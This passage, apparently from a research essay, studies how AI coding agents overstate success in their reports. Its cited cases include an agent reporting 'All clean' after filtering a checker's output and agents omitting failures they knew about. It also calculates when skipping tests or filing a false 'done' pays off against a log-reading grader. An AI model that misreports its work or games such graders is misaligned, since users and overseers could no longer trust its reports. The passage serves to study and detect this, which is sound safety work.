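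An agent that treats passing its own check as proof will file many false reports, even if it never skips a check. In the report example, the agent should say "done" only if it is more than two-thirds sure. If it passed its own check and had the average record of the agents in this study, its probability of being right would be 0.52, and the expected payoff of "done" would be about −4.5. Of the ten models, only Claude Opus 4.8, at 67.3%, would be above two-thirds after passing its first check.

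Yang and colleagues found this pattern in real coding sessions. Besides sampling reports, they sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In 56 of the 339, the agent had treated a real but limited step as proof of something larger. One agent started a plugin in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a count of 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. These cases include only mistakes that users noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes that nobody sees.

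Agents also leave things they know out of their reports. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked agents 4,799 questions about their own work on 37 coding tasks, and the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A model that read only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. In one run, an agent discovered that, with certain settings, a password change could crash a website for a user on a second device, but its progress reports never explained this. The agent had done the check and could give the result if asked. The questions came from the record of what each agent had done, so they couldn't reveal checks that no agent ran.

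Agents also often fail to use evidence, as did those that passed over complete solutions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 95 failed runs. It found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

### Graders that read the log

These studies suggest that the most common failures are weak checks, unused results and inflated reports, and that outright refusal to look is rare. This pattern could change if developers start training against false reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. Simply asking the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims caught 60%. Both rates are well above one-third, the detection rate at which a false "done"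 stops raising the agent's expected payoff in the report example.

But such a detector can only compare a report with the record. If an agent sees its test fail and reports "done", the log contradicts the report, but if it never runs the test, the log contains no contradiction. Yang and colleagues didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because no test supported it. Suppose a grader of this kind catches 87% of false reports that follow a logged failure, but only 20% of those that follow no test. The agent would admit a failure it had seen, since a false "done" would then be worth about −16. But it would expect 8.8 from reporting "done" without testing and 8 from testing first, so the detector would make testing worth −0.8, the same as a duty to admit faults does. Graders can avoid this by requiring evidence of a passed test for every "done", as the section on triggered commitments described.

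### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varied what agents gained or lost during training by checking. A researcher could do so by training copies of one model on programming tasks with an optional, reliable test, and independently varying what the agent loses by running the test, the grader's detection rate and the agent's commitments. To create a commitment, the system could automatically file "not confirmed" whenever a test fails. With the payoffs from the report example and an agent whose programs are right 80% of the time, the net value of running the test in each version would be as follows.

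| | Test free, no commitment | Test free, commitment | Test costs 1, no commitment | Test costs 1, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader catches 20% of false reports | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Grader catches all false reports | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In the top left version, training should not push the agent toward or away from testing, so it is the baseline for the others. If models learn to economize, testing should fall where the test costs 1 and the grader is weak. If models learn from commitments not to look, testing should also fall in the version where the test is free but a failure forces an admission, a case no existing study covers. If testing stays the same in all eight versions, carelessness or a habit from earlier training is the better explanation.

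For the results to be meaningful, the researcher should supply the test, because agents' own tests miss so many errors that running them could be worthless under any grader. The tasks would need to stay hard enough that the model keeps making mistakes, since it gains less from testing as it improves. Each version would need several training runs, and the model would have to test some of the time at the start. The bluffing experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* showed that a model which stops trying something early may never learn that it has become worthwhile.

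To tell a habit from a decision, the researcher could then stop training and change the prompt. The new prompt would truthfully tell models trained with a free test, a weak grader and a commitment that the grader now catches every false report. A model that weighs its payoffs should start testing at once, and stop again if the prompt restores the old grader. If a model passes a quiz about the new rules but still skips a free test that is now worth 4 points to it, then it understands the payoffs and is skipping the test out of habit from training.
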